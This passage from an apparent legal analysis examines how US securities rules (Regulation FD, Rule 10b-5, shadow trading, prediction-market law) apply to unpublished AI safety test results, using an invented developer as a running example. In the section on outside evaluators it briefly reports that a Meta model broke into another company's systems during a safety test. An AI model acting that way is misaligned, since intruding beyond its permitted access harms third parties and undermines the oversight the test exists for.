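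Even these people may hear the news early if they owe the company a duty of trust, as its lawyers and bankers do, or if they expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and the SEC accepts one made after an accidental disclosure if the listener has not already traded or told someone else. The SEC removed a separate exclusion for credit rating agencies in 2010, so they now need to fit one of the others. Another exclusion covers specified communications in registered share offerings, such as the prospectus.

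A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must then tell the public at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must tell the public as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours after a senior official learns of the problem or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

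Suppose the invented developer's finance chief tells a fund manager at dinner on a Friday that the new model "won't be out this month after all", thinking the delay is common knowledge. At 8 p.m. the head of investor relations hears about the remark and realises that the delay is not public. Twenty-four hours would end on Saturday evening, but the exchange does not open again until 9:30 a.m. on Monday, so the company must disclose the delay publicly by then at the latest. If the head of investor relations had realised this at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, the deadline would be 11 a.m. on Wednesday. The company can meet the deadline with a Form 8-K or another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release.

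It is often unclear whether a test result is material, and a company that wrongly decides a result is immaterial is liable only if no reasonable person in its position would have decided the same. The SEC noted that the same mistake could be reckless in a prepared statement but excusable in an impromptu answer to a surprising question. Only the SEC can enforce the rule. Shareholders cannot sue a company for breaking it, and breaking it does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5.

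A company may give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if the analyst can combine it with other information to work out something important. But it may not split a material fact into pieces and disclose them separately. Suppose an executive refuses to discuss the uplift trial but tells an analyst that the biology team has cancelled its holidays, the launch event has no venue and the safety committee is meeting every day. The executive has probably disclosed a material fact in pieces.

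The SEC last amended the main section of Regulation FD in 2011. In May 2026 the agency proposed letting listed companies report to investors twice a year instead of every quarter. The proposal would leave Regulation FD unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Schrand, Zhu and colleagues criticised it in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). If the SEC adopts it, some developers could go longer between required reports, and investors would have more reason to look for information in private conversations.

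### Who can hear a result early

| Recipient | Does the rule cover this listener? | Usual basis for telling them early |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Usually not, unless it owns shares or has ties to an investment firm | Confidentiality agreement |
| US or UK government testers | Not in that role | Outside the rule, often with a confidentiality agreement as well |
| Cloud partner that owns shares | Yes, if it can be expected to trade on the news | Confidentiality agreement |
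| Ordinary business customer | Usually not | Ordinary business communication |
| Bank with a brokerage arm | Yes | Confidentiality agreement |

An outside evaluator is normally a contractor, and its work requires nonpublic information. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The outside firm Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, according to reporting that Nolan summarises. Such a contractor can know about an incident at a listed company before almost anyone else. If the contractor has promised confidentiality, the developer can discuss the incident with it freely, even if the promise does not mention trading.

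The difficult cases involve people with two roles. An academic who grades transcripts for a developer may also advise a hedge fund, and an evaluation organisation may hold the developer's shares in its endowment. They can still do the work, but the developer needs an express agreement with them, not just a general understanding that test results are sensitive.

Briefing government testers on a result is not selective disclosure under the SEC's rule, even if the result is plainly material, because the rule covers only disclosures to people who are likely to trade or to advise others on trading. The SEC originally proposed covering disclosures to anyone outside the company, but narrowed the rule after companies objected that it would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators.

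In the United States, these briefings go mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI models with few or no safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. CAISI oversees a testing group that draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security as well as the intelligence and health agencies, so a result could reach many officials. The government has not published the terms of the agreements. The same reasoning applies when a US-listed developer briefs the UK AI Security Institute, because it is also a government body.

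A government can also be an investor, as the US government became in 2025 when it took a large stake in the chipmaker Intel. If it bought a similar stake in an AI developer, the developer would have to consider whether it was giving safety briefings to a shareholder that might trade. A part-time government adviser who also works for an investment firm raises a similar problem, because the rule covers people associated with such firms. Express confidentiality agreements would solve both problems. An official could still leak a result to a hedge fund, but if the developer wasn't involved, it has made no disclosure of its own and the 24-hour clock does not start.

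Amazon and Google each own a large stake in Anthropic and also sell its models through their cloud services. Their engineers may need to prepare for a launch before the public knows the date. Because both companies are shareholders, telling them early can be a problem if anyone could foresee that they would trade on the information. Even if a company has held its stake for years, its finance department could be planning a sale. The safest course is a confidentiality agreement that covers test results and release plans as well as technical details. An older cloud contract may cover only technical details.

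Even a short confirmation can disclose nonpublic information. Suppose the developer in the invented case has publicly announced a day 30 launch, and a cloud partner asks on day 22 whether that date still holds. SEC staff guidance on private confirmations of public forecasts suggests looking at what the answer adds to the original forecast and how much time has passed. By day 22 the developer has made its threshold decision and briefed the government, so a "yes" would reveal that neither had delayed the launch.

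Regulation FD covers what a company tells others about itself, so it doesn't apply to facts that a partner discovers for itself, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did when they tested Fable.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest known case of a developer sharing a dangerous capability with selected companies before general release. It began in April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also had access. According to Anthropic, many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so they had seen what it could do before the public knew.

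In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining the programme and said that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a permanent programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

Regulation FD did not apply to Anthropic when it started Project Glasswing in April, because it was still private. Now that it is listed, starting a similar programme with an unannounced model would require more care. Giving access to most technology companies would be an ordinary business matter, but JPMorganChase's group includes brokerage and investment management businesses, and US securities law treats companies under common control with a broker as associated with it. The bank's security team would therefore be among the recipients the rule covers, even though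 its job is to fix software. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions* shows that other financial firms were also going to get access.

Glasswing originally had a nondisclosure agreement, and a similar agreement would bring the bank within the confidentiality exclusion. But secrecy can work against the programme's purpose. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, the agreement kept findings inside the group until May, when Anthropic allowed the partners to warn regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. On the same day, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, released a letter urging that change. The concern was that a small bank or hospital might be running software with a flaw that a large Glasswing member already knew about.

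A listed developer can meet both needs by separating two kinds of information. Partners should be free to share flaws they find in software, because other users need to fix them. The unreleased model's overall performance and planned release date are information about the developer and can stay confidential. The separation is imperfect, because anyone who saw several partners issue unusually large batches of fixes could guess that they had a powerful new tool. American Banker notes that Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in a single day in May, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. Investors would be free to use a conclusion drawn from public facts like these.

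### The comparison with bank ratings

US law has long allowed the government to know things about listed banks that their shareholders do not, though investors might object to this arrangement for listed companies in general. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Investors would value these ratings, but federal rules generally forbid a bank to reveal its own. The main reasons are that a bad rating could start a run on the bank and that managers will be more open with examiners if their conversations stay private.

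Secrecy can hurt investors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this from the Federal Reserve's review the following month, after shareholders had lost nearly everything.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies well to AI, because a developer is more likely to give testers a model without safeguards if a bad result will not immediately reach its competitors and the press. The argument about bank runs applies only in part. A poor test result does not lead customers to withdraw deposits, but publishing the details could help attackers.

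The bank regime also has two features that AI testing lacks. Banks must publish detailed accounts, so an investor who never sees a bank's rating can still examine the loans and losses behind it. The rating criteria are also public, even though the ratings are secret.

### The unpublished US testing framework

In August 2026 the Trump administration briefed a small group of AI companies on a new voluntary framework for testing models before release, but did not publish it. Nolan reported that developers could submit a model for up to 30 days and that officials wanted versions as close to launch as possible. The public does not know the capability thresholds or the names of the "trusted partners" that get early access to the strongest models. The June executive order behind the framework allows the government to classify the process for deciding which models the framework covers. In November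 The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

There is a reasonable security argument for some of this secrecy. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. Hostile governments could learn which abilities US officials worry about and which they have not thought to test. Publishing a list of organisations with early access would also show hackers where to look for an unreleased model.

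On the other side, the few who know the rules have an advantage over everyone else. If the developer in the invented case submits its model on day 12 and the review takes the full 30 days, the launch moves from day 30 to day 42. Someone who knew the test score and the government's threshold could predict the delay, but an investor with only the company's public statements could not. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer models with government approval, and they cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argued that the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good, because neither the framework nor the results are public.

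Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern different parts of the framework. Test questions and details of vulnerabilities need protection, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency makes the decision or, in general terms, what makes a model subject to review. Publishing those rules would remove part of the insiders' advantage without revealing any company's result. Bank regulators already make roughly this distinction.

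## Trading on an unpublished result

Developers can brief outsiders early under confidentiality agreements, which also create most of the duties that stop those outsiders from trading. US courts derived the offence of insider trading from Rule 10b-5's prohibition on deception, so a person who trades on an unpublished test result breaks the rule only if they deceive someone to whom they owe a duty. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter because it prohibits anyone from trading on information they know or ought to know is inside information, whether or not they owe anyone a duty.

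### The employee who sells

Under the classical theory of insider trading, directors, officers and employees who trade their own company's securities owe a duty to the shareholders on the other side of the trade, including buyers who become shareholders through it. Under the rule from *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, they must therefore disclose any MNPI they have or abstain from trading. The SEC has to show that the trader owed this duty, bought or sold the company's securities while aware of MNPI, and acted with scienter. An employee usually has no right to publish a test result, so in practice the employee has to abstain.

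Suppose a safety researcher at the invented developer sells $300,000 of shares on day 1. The expected loss from the result was 1.25% of the company's value, so the sale saves the researcher $3,750 on average, or $45,000 if the government forces a withdrawal. The researcher risks criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to three times the loss avoided. A researcher who sells to buy a house faces nearly the same legal risk, because the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 requires only that the seller was aware of the information, except in courts that require proof that the seller used it.

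A researcher can trade illegally on a result without having seen the score. In 2017 a technology executive at Equifax, a credit reporting company, inferred from unusual requests to his team that hackers had breached the company. He looked up how a similar breach had affected a rival's share price, then sold shares for more than $950,000 before Equifax disclosed the breach. He avoided a loss of about $117,000, pleaded guilty and went to prison for four months. An engineer who inferred a failed safety review from a sudden freeze on a training run, and traded on it, could be in the same position.

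### Outsiders who promised to keep quiet

Courts can treat a consultant as a temporary insider, with the same duty as an employee, if the company shares information for its own purposes and expects confidentiality. The misappropriation theory covers most other outsiders. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the defendant was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He did no work on the bid, but bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but the Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while secretly using their information for himself.

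Misappropriation requires a person to owe the source of material information a duty of trust or confidence, and to trade on that information secretly and with scienter. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, the duty can come from an agreement to keep the information confidential, a history of sharing confidences, or a close family relationship.

A nonprofit evaluator might test an unreleased model, see it defeat a listed company's security product, and short that company's shares (bet that they will fall). The classical theory does not apply, because the evaluator has no tie to the security company. If the evaluator promised the developer confidentiality and the result is material to the security company, the misappropriation theory probably applies, regardless of the nonprofit's good purposes.

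A defence lawyer could make two arguments. First, a promise to keep a result secret may not include a promise not to trade on it. In *SEC v. Cuban* (2009), a federal trial judge held that a confidentiality agreement alone was not enough for liability, but an appeals court set the decision aside a year later without settling the question. Second, under *O'Hagan* the wrong lies in deceiving the source of the information, so an evaluator who tells the developer about the planned trade beforehand deceives nobody under Rule 10b-5, though the trade may still be a breach of contract.

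Auditors are a close parallel to evaluators because they also learn about companies in order to check them. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covered one such case in September.

Someone who has made no promise is much freer to trade. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and shared them with Muddy Waters, an investment firm. Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's shares and then published the findings. Neither firm had obtained the information in confidence from St. Jude, so the misappropriation theory did not apply. An independent researcher who discovers a dangerous capability in a publicly available model could similarly trade first and publish later. The profits might pay for testing that nobody else would fund, but they also reward researchers for making the finding sound as alarming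 as possible.

Suppose a bank has early access to the model under a confidentiality agreement. If one of its security engineers uses the model to find serious flaws in a vendor's software and then shorts the vendor's stock, the engineer is misusing information that belongs to the developer, the bank or both. The engineer's duty to the bank is enough for liability, even if the developer's contract is badly drafted. If the bank itself decides to trade, only its promises to the developer and the vendor restrict it, so the wording of those promises matters a great deal.

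### Passing it on

Tipping law determines when a person who neither ran the test nor signed an agreement is liable. In the leading case, *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance group told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the group was faking its assets. Dirks investigated, and clients he told sold more than $16 million of the group's securities before the fraud became public. The Supreme Court held that a tippee inherits the insider's duty only if the insider breached it by disclosing the information for a personal benefit and the tippee knew or should have known of the breach. It cleared Dirks because the former officer had wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing from doing so.

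A personal benefit need not be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), an investment banker had given merger tips to his brother, who passed them to a relative by marriage. The Court unanimously held that a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades on it is enough, because it resembles making the trade oneself and giving them the profits.

An engineer who tells a sister about the uplift trial so that she can sell her shares is therefore liable, and so is the sister if she understands that the tip is improper. An engineer who gives the result to a hedge fund in the hope of a job there also clearly receives a personal benefit. But an engineer who takes the result to a journalist or a member of Congress out of fear that the company will release a dangerous model receives no personal benefit, so under *Dirks* this is not illegal tipping, even if a reader later trades on the story.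 The developer could still sue for breach of confidence, and an engineer who sold shares before disclosing the result would lose most of this protection.

### Plans made in advance

Staff who see test results all year could rarely sell if they had to wait until they knew nothing material. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence if they adopt a written trading plan while unaware of MNPI. The plan must fix the amount, price and date of future trades, or a formula for them, and the trades can then go ahead whatever the staff later learn. Staff must also act in good faith and not influence the trades afterwards. The SEC tightened the conditions in 2022, after complaints that executives were adopting plans just before bad news.

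| Condition | Directors and officers | Other people | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first trade | At least 90 days, and up to 120 if the results for that quarter come out late | 30 days | None |
| Written statement that they know no MNPI | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on overlapping plans and plans for a single trade | Yes | Yes | No |

In the example, an executive at the hypothetical developer hears the uplift result on day 0 and adopts a selling plan on day 5. If the result is material, the plan provides no defence and the executive's written statement is false. In 2024 a jury convicted the chairman of the health company Ontrak, who had adopted selling plans after learning that the company's largest customer was likely to leave.

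The waiting period does limit the harm, because the executive's plan could not start selling shares until about day 95. If the system card came out on day 30 and included the result, the information would be public before any sale, and the executive would no longer need a defence. The danger is greater when the company doesn't release the model. A company that finds an ability so alarming that it shelves the model may publish nothing for a year, so the result can still be nonpublic after the waiting period ends.

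The SEC's rule restrains people who trade on a result more than those who cancel a planned trade because of one. An executive with an existing plan to sell might see a test showing that the new model is far ahead of its rivals, and cancel the sales. Cancelling doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, because no sale takes place, although a habit of cancelling at lucky moments undermines the claim that other trades were made in good faith.

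### The company as a trader

A company that buys back its own shares has the same duty to disclose or abstain as its employees. Buybacks are usually a problem when the unpublished result is good news for the company, because shareholders who sell to it lose out if it knows that the shares are about to rise. A cyber score that would open up a lucrative security business could matter more to a buyback than the success of the 12 novices.

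The company has no mandatory waiting period, so its main safeguard is its own process for checking what it knows. In 2018 the oil refiner Andeavor bought back $250 million of shares while its chief executive was about to resume merger talks with a larger competitor. Its lawyers had concluded that a deal was too uncertain to be material, without asking the chief executive how likely it was. In 2020 Andeavor paid $20 million to settle SEC charges that its internal controls were inadequate. The SEC did not accuse it of insider trading. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if its finance department approved a buyback on day 3 without asking the evaluation team whether any trial had just ended.

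Staff at private developers often sell their shares through tender offers, in which investors or the company offer to buy from many employees at a set price. Rule 10b-5 applies to these sales too. An employee who sells after seeing the uplift result has the same duty as the researcher at the listed developer, and the buyer has fewer public sources from which to learn the truth. Professional buyers sometimes sign letters accepting that the seller may know more than they do. Such a letter can make it hard for the buyer to sue for fraud, but it does not bind the SEC.

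When a company buys shares from its employees, it usually knows more than they do. Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, bought shares from its staff at a low valuation while it was exploring a sale of the business. A former employee sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a jury award of about $1.5 million under Rule 10b-5. A private AI developer should therefore decide before each offer whether its recent test results are material and, if they are, either give participants enough information or postpone the offer. Opening the offer between two major rounds of testing reduces the problem, but developers test so often that they may struggle to find a gap.

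### SEC v. Panuwat and shadow trading

A result showing dangerous cyber capabilities may affect security companies' shares far more than the developer's, as the fall in security shares after the Mythos news suggested. Trading in another company's shares on such information is called shadow trading, and the SEC has taken only one such case to a jury.

In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer drug company, expecting the news to make investors value similar companies more highly. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when the deal became public, and he made roughly $107,000. The SEC did not allege that he had received confidential information from Incyte.

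Bondi, Donahue and Wheatley (2024), in *SEC Wins Trial Involving First-Ever Shadow Trading Case*, describe the theory as an extension of misappropriation. Panuwat allegedly deceived his own employer, Medivation. The law firm Proskauer lists three possible sources of his duty: Medivation's trading policy, which covered the securities of "another publicly traded company"; his confidentiality agreement, which barred personal use of its information; and the common law, which imposes a duty on employees entrusted with an employer's secrets. The jury took just over two hours to find him liable in April 2024. That September, according to Baker and Erroll (2024) in *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, the judge imposed the maximum penalty the SEC had sought: a fine of three times his profit and a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

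The SEC also had to show that news about Medivation was material to Incyte. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, the trial court considered the news material because the two companies belonged to a small niche of the drug market. It is still unclear how close such a link must be. An AI developer's model that breaks a particular vendor's product has an obvious link to that vendor. A general advance in cyber ability is more loosely linked to dozens of companies, and a trader could reasonably doubt which way their shares would move.

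Panuwat appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, heard arguments on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the judges as divided. The trading policy listed "significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors", and Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte was none of these. The trial judge had treated the list as examples only, because it followed the word "including". Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch" and said that the policy clearly favoured Panuwat. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sympathetic to the verdict, and suggested that any evidence that the companies competed might be enough to uphold it despite an error in one of the jury instructions.

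VanDyke also asked whether a written policy should override the general duty that comes with being trusted with information. If it does, an employer that writes a narrow policy in effect lets its staff trade in other companies' shares. Akin Gump thought that even VanDyke's remarks pointed at most to a new trial, not to a win for Panuwat. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. A ruling for the SEC would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept the theory that shadow trading is illegal insider trading.

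Many of the largest AI developers are in California, so the Ninth Circuit's answer will bind the trial courts where the SEC would probably sue their staff. Until the Ninth Circuit rules, a researcher who shorts a security company because of an unpublished result is relying on the wording of an employment policy and on an unsettled point of law.

### How common is this kind of trading?

*Shadow Trading* (Mehta, Reeb and Zhao, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on shadow trading. In the period before a company released important news, trading in the shares of its business partners and competitors showed more statistical signs that some traders knew more than others. The study suggests that insiders avoid their own company's shares, where compliance staff are watching, and trade in related ones.

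But the measures detect informed trading and don't identify who is doing it. A skilled analyst who guesses one company's news from public clues will also trade in its partners, and those trades look similar in the data. The study is good evidence that valuable information affects trading in linked companies' shares early, but weaker evidence of how much of that information comes from insiders.

*Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) examines a case closer to a cyber evaluation. It compares options trading in companies that were about to disclose a breach with trading in similar companies that had not been breached. Trading volume and the number of outstanding options were both abnormally high for the breached companies before disclosure. Hackers, employees, investigators or anyone they told could have placed those trades. Mitts and Talley argue that this trading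 is more worrying than ordinary informed trading because a person can profit from creating or exploiting the weakness as well as from knowing about it.

A model that finds software flaws cheaply would give more people the knowledge such traders need. Neither study covers AI test results, so how often anyone trades on them is unknown.

### Government testers and the meaning of property

Officials who test models may know both the results and how the government will respond, which makes their information some of the most valuable. The STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that members of Congress, their staff and federal employees owe a duty of trust to the government and the public regarding information they learn at work. A CAISI employee who shorts a developer's stock before an adverse finding becomes public can therefore violate Rule 10b-5. The act does not cover officials at the UK AI Security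 Institute, but their duties to their employer could support a misappropriation case over trades in US shares.

Prosecutors often add a charge of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to take money or property but does not have to involve a security or, if the information was stolen, a tipper who gained a personal benefit. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a consultant had learned in advance of cuts in federal Medicare payments and told hedge fund staff, who bet against the companies that would suffer. The jury acquitted the defendants under Rule 10b-5 but convicted them of wire fraud and related offences. The Second Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the agency's confidential plans were not its property, because they were part of its work as a regulator and had no economic value to the agency.

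The decision suggests that the law may treat two secrets about an AI test differently, even when the same official holds both. The government's plan to restrict a model resembles the Medicare plan, so a wire fraud charge for trading on it would be hard to sustain. The developer's unpublished score, however, is confidential business information, which the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) can be property, so an official who trades on the score may face that charge. Both trades could still violate Rule 10b-5, so *Blaszczak* narrows prosecutors' options without making such trading lawful.

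Even a company's information does not always qualify. In 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the conviction of an employee at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before they appeared on its homepage. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) explains that the information must have commercial value to the company. A launch date that rivals would want to know should pass that test. A raw safety score is more debatable, though a developer could point to the cost of the evaluation and to the plans that depend on the result.

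### Betting on a launch date

Prediction markets let people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as the release of a model by a certain date. Traders can profit from a test result in these markets even when it would barely move a share price. Suppose that on day 12 the market price implies an 85% chance that the invented developer will launch by day 30, so a "no" contract paying $1 costs 15 cents. Someone on the safety committee knows the chance of a delay past day 30 is 90%. If the market can absorb the order, $3,000 buys 20,000 contracts, with an expected profit of $15,000. Shorting $3,000 of the developer's shares would earn about $56 if they fell by 1.88%.

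The main US rule here is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which copies much of Rule 10b-5 for commodities and swaps. It prohibits trading on misappropriated information but does not impose a general duty to disclose, because businesses have always used commodity markets to hedge based on what they privately know. The rule applies to a prediction market contract only if the contract is a swap or otherwise falls under the CFTC's authority. Sidley (2026) notes that, under the statute, a swap can be a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

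OpenAI has already dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, WIRED reported in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, OpenAI did not reveal who the employee was or what the trades concerned, so there is no evidence that they involved a safety test. The data company Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. That pattern suggests insider trading, but one person can open many accounts, and a search through years of bets will find some lucky clusters that are innocent.

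On 27 May 2026, prosecutors in New York brought the first criminal case against an employee of a listed company over such bets. They charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer based in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a parallel civil suit. The case concerns search data rather than safety tests. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used internal data to bet on Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025 and made $1.2 million on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Google said that he had accessed marketing material with a tool open to all employees, and that betting on it was a serious breach of its policies.

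Spagnuolo asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting WIRED, gives the defence's three main arguments:

- The bets were gambling and not swaps. If a list of popular searches counts as an economic event, his lawyers say, so does a charity raffle.
- US law does not reach a foreigner in Zurich who bets on a foreign platform.
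- The data had no commercial value to Google, so there was no property to steal.

The second argument may be the most awkward for the government. Akin Gump points out that prosecutors have not alleged that anyone on either side of the contracts was in the United States, and that Polymarket's international platform bars Americans. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

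An earlier prosecution may settle the swap question sooner. Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier, has pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, allegedly making about $400,000. His lawyers argue that commodities law does not cover the bets and that government secrets are not property, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The CFTC's civil case was the first to use the "Eddie Murphy rule" against the misuse of government information, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). The rule bars federal employees from trading commodities and swaps on such information. It is nicknamed after a star of *Trading Places*, a film whose villains try to profit from a stolen crop report. On 7 December, Van Dyke's trial was about to open with the swap question still undecided, according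 to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

Appeals courts disagree about how far federal law governs these markets. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi, another prediction market, in a dispute over Nevada's power to regulate its sports contracts. Law360's *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split* describes the resulting split. A contract on a model's launch date is easier to classify as a swap than a contract on a football match or a list of celebrities, because the launch of a flagship model directly affects revenue. Even if Spagnuolo wins, an AI employee who bets on a launch from an office in San Francisco should not expect the same result.

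### Controls on trading, and their limits

Companies also have a reason to prevent insider trading by their staff, because an employer that recklessly ignores the likelihood of it can be penalized too. Most listed companies let employees trade only in a window that opens a day or two after quarterly results and closes before the end of the next quarter. That window is set by the accounting schedule, but a test can end at any time, so in the invented case the window could easily be open on day 0.

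The usual remedy is a special trading blackout for the people who know the result. But if the company imposes one only after an alarming score, everyone who receives the notice can infer that the score was alarming. A better rule is to bar the evaluation team from trading when each major trial starts and lift the ban when the result is public or plainly immaterial, so that the ban reveals nothing about the score. This rule burdens staff who may hold most of their wealth in the company's shares. If trials overlap all year, they can hardly ever sell, and they will rarely have a time when they have no inside information and can adopt a trading plan. A company could ease this by having new team members set up a long-term trading plan before they see their first result.

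A restricted list names other companies whose shares staff may not trade. For a cyber evaluation, it might include the vendors whose products the model attacked. A short list is a clue to what the model did, especially if a name is added suddenly. A permanent ban on trading shares in individual security companies avoids that problem, and staff can still own them through diversified funds. But the ban would miss some affected companies, such as the ordinary software companies whose shares fell in April.

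Under *Panuwat*, an employer that adopts a broad trading policy deters more trading but also makes its staff's duty clearer and easier for the SEC to enforce. Panuwat's side argued on appeal that a ruling against him would allow companies to adopt vague policies, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. An AI developer can reduce that concern by naming the kinds of companies its policy covers and by expressly including prediction markets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) urges companies to check that their policies address such contracts.

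Contracts with outside evaluators should include a promise not to trade as well as one of confidentiality, which closes the gap left by *Cuban*. The promise not to trade should bind individual staff, cover the developer, affected companies and event contracts, and last until the result is public. The contract must also leave evaluators free to report suspected securities violations to the SEC, because the agency's whistleblower rules forbid agreements that impede such reports. A nonprofit with fifteen staff probably cannot monitor its employees' brokerage accounts the way a large audit firm can, and the developer has no right to look at those accounts unless the contract provides one.

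Prediction markets are even harder to police. Polymarket records trades on a public ledger, so investigators can trace the money, but the accounts don't show their owners' names, and an employer cannot routinely match them to its staff. Such controls mostly work on people who want to obey the rules and need to know what they are.

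## When a company must disclose a result

A company that has stopped its staff from trading on a test result can often keep the result private. US disclosure rules apply to specific reports and events, which do not include capability tests. How long the company may stay silent depends on when its next report is due and whether anything has happened that the SEC, a stock exchange or an AI safety law requires it to report.

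### Silence and Rule 10b-5

In the US Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued Macquarie over an omission from its public documents. A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

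The investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the cap as a known trend, and that breaking those rules was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements, and omissions that make "statements made" misleading. If a company has said nothing on a subject, which lawyers call a pure omission, it has made no statement that the omission could make misleading. The Court contrasted this with the law on registration statements, which does create liability for leaving out a required fact.

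Suppose the developer in the invented case never mentions biology tests to investors, and the 12 successes come to light a year later. Even if the company should have discussed the result in a quarterly report, its shareholders could not recover their losses under Rule 10b-5(b) for that omission alone. Under *Macquarie*, they can sue under that rule only if the omission made something else the company said misleading, but AI developers say a great deal about safety. The SEC can still bring a case over the missing disclosure. The Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes, could apply to a pure omission.

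Stock exchange rules come closer to a general duty to disclose. Nasdaq, where Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic are listed, requires companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, and the New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule. Read literally, these rules would cover a material uplift result. But Nasdaq lets a company delay disclosure if it can keep the news confidential and publishing would harm its legitimate plans. Courts have generally not allowed shareholders to sue over a breach of exchange rules, so the SEC is a greater risk to a company that stays silent.

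### Quarterly and annual reports

Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what company reports must contain, has two items that could cover a test result. One of them, Item 105, requires a company to describe the material risks of investing in it. The company does this in its annual report and updates the risks in its quarterly reports if they change materially. A developer can usually meet this requirement by explaining that safety testing may delay or prevent a release, without giving any score.

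Item 303 is more demanding. Management must discuss known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. SEC guidance puts "reasonably likely" below "more likely than not" but above "remote". Unlike the *Basic* test, this standard has a minimum probability, so it can exclude rare disasters. In the invented case, management could treat the 5% chance of a forced withdrawal as remote and leave it out of the Item 303 discussion, although it made up more than half of the expected loss.

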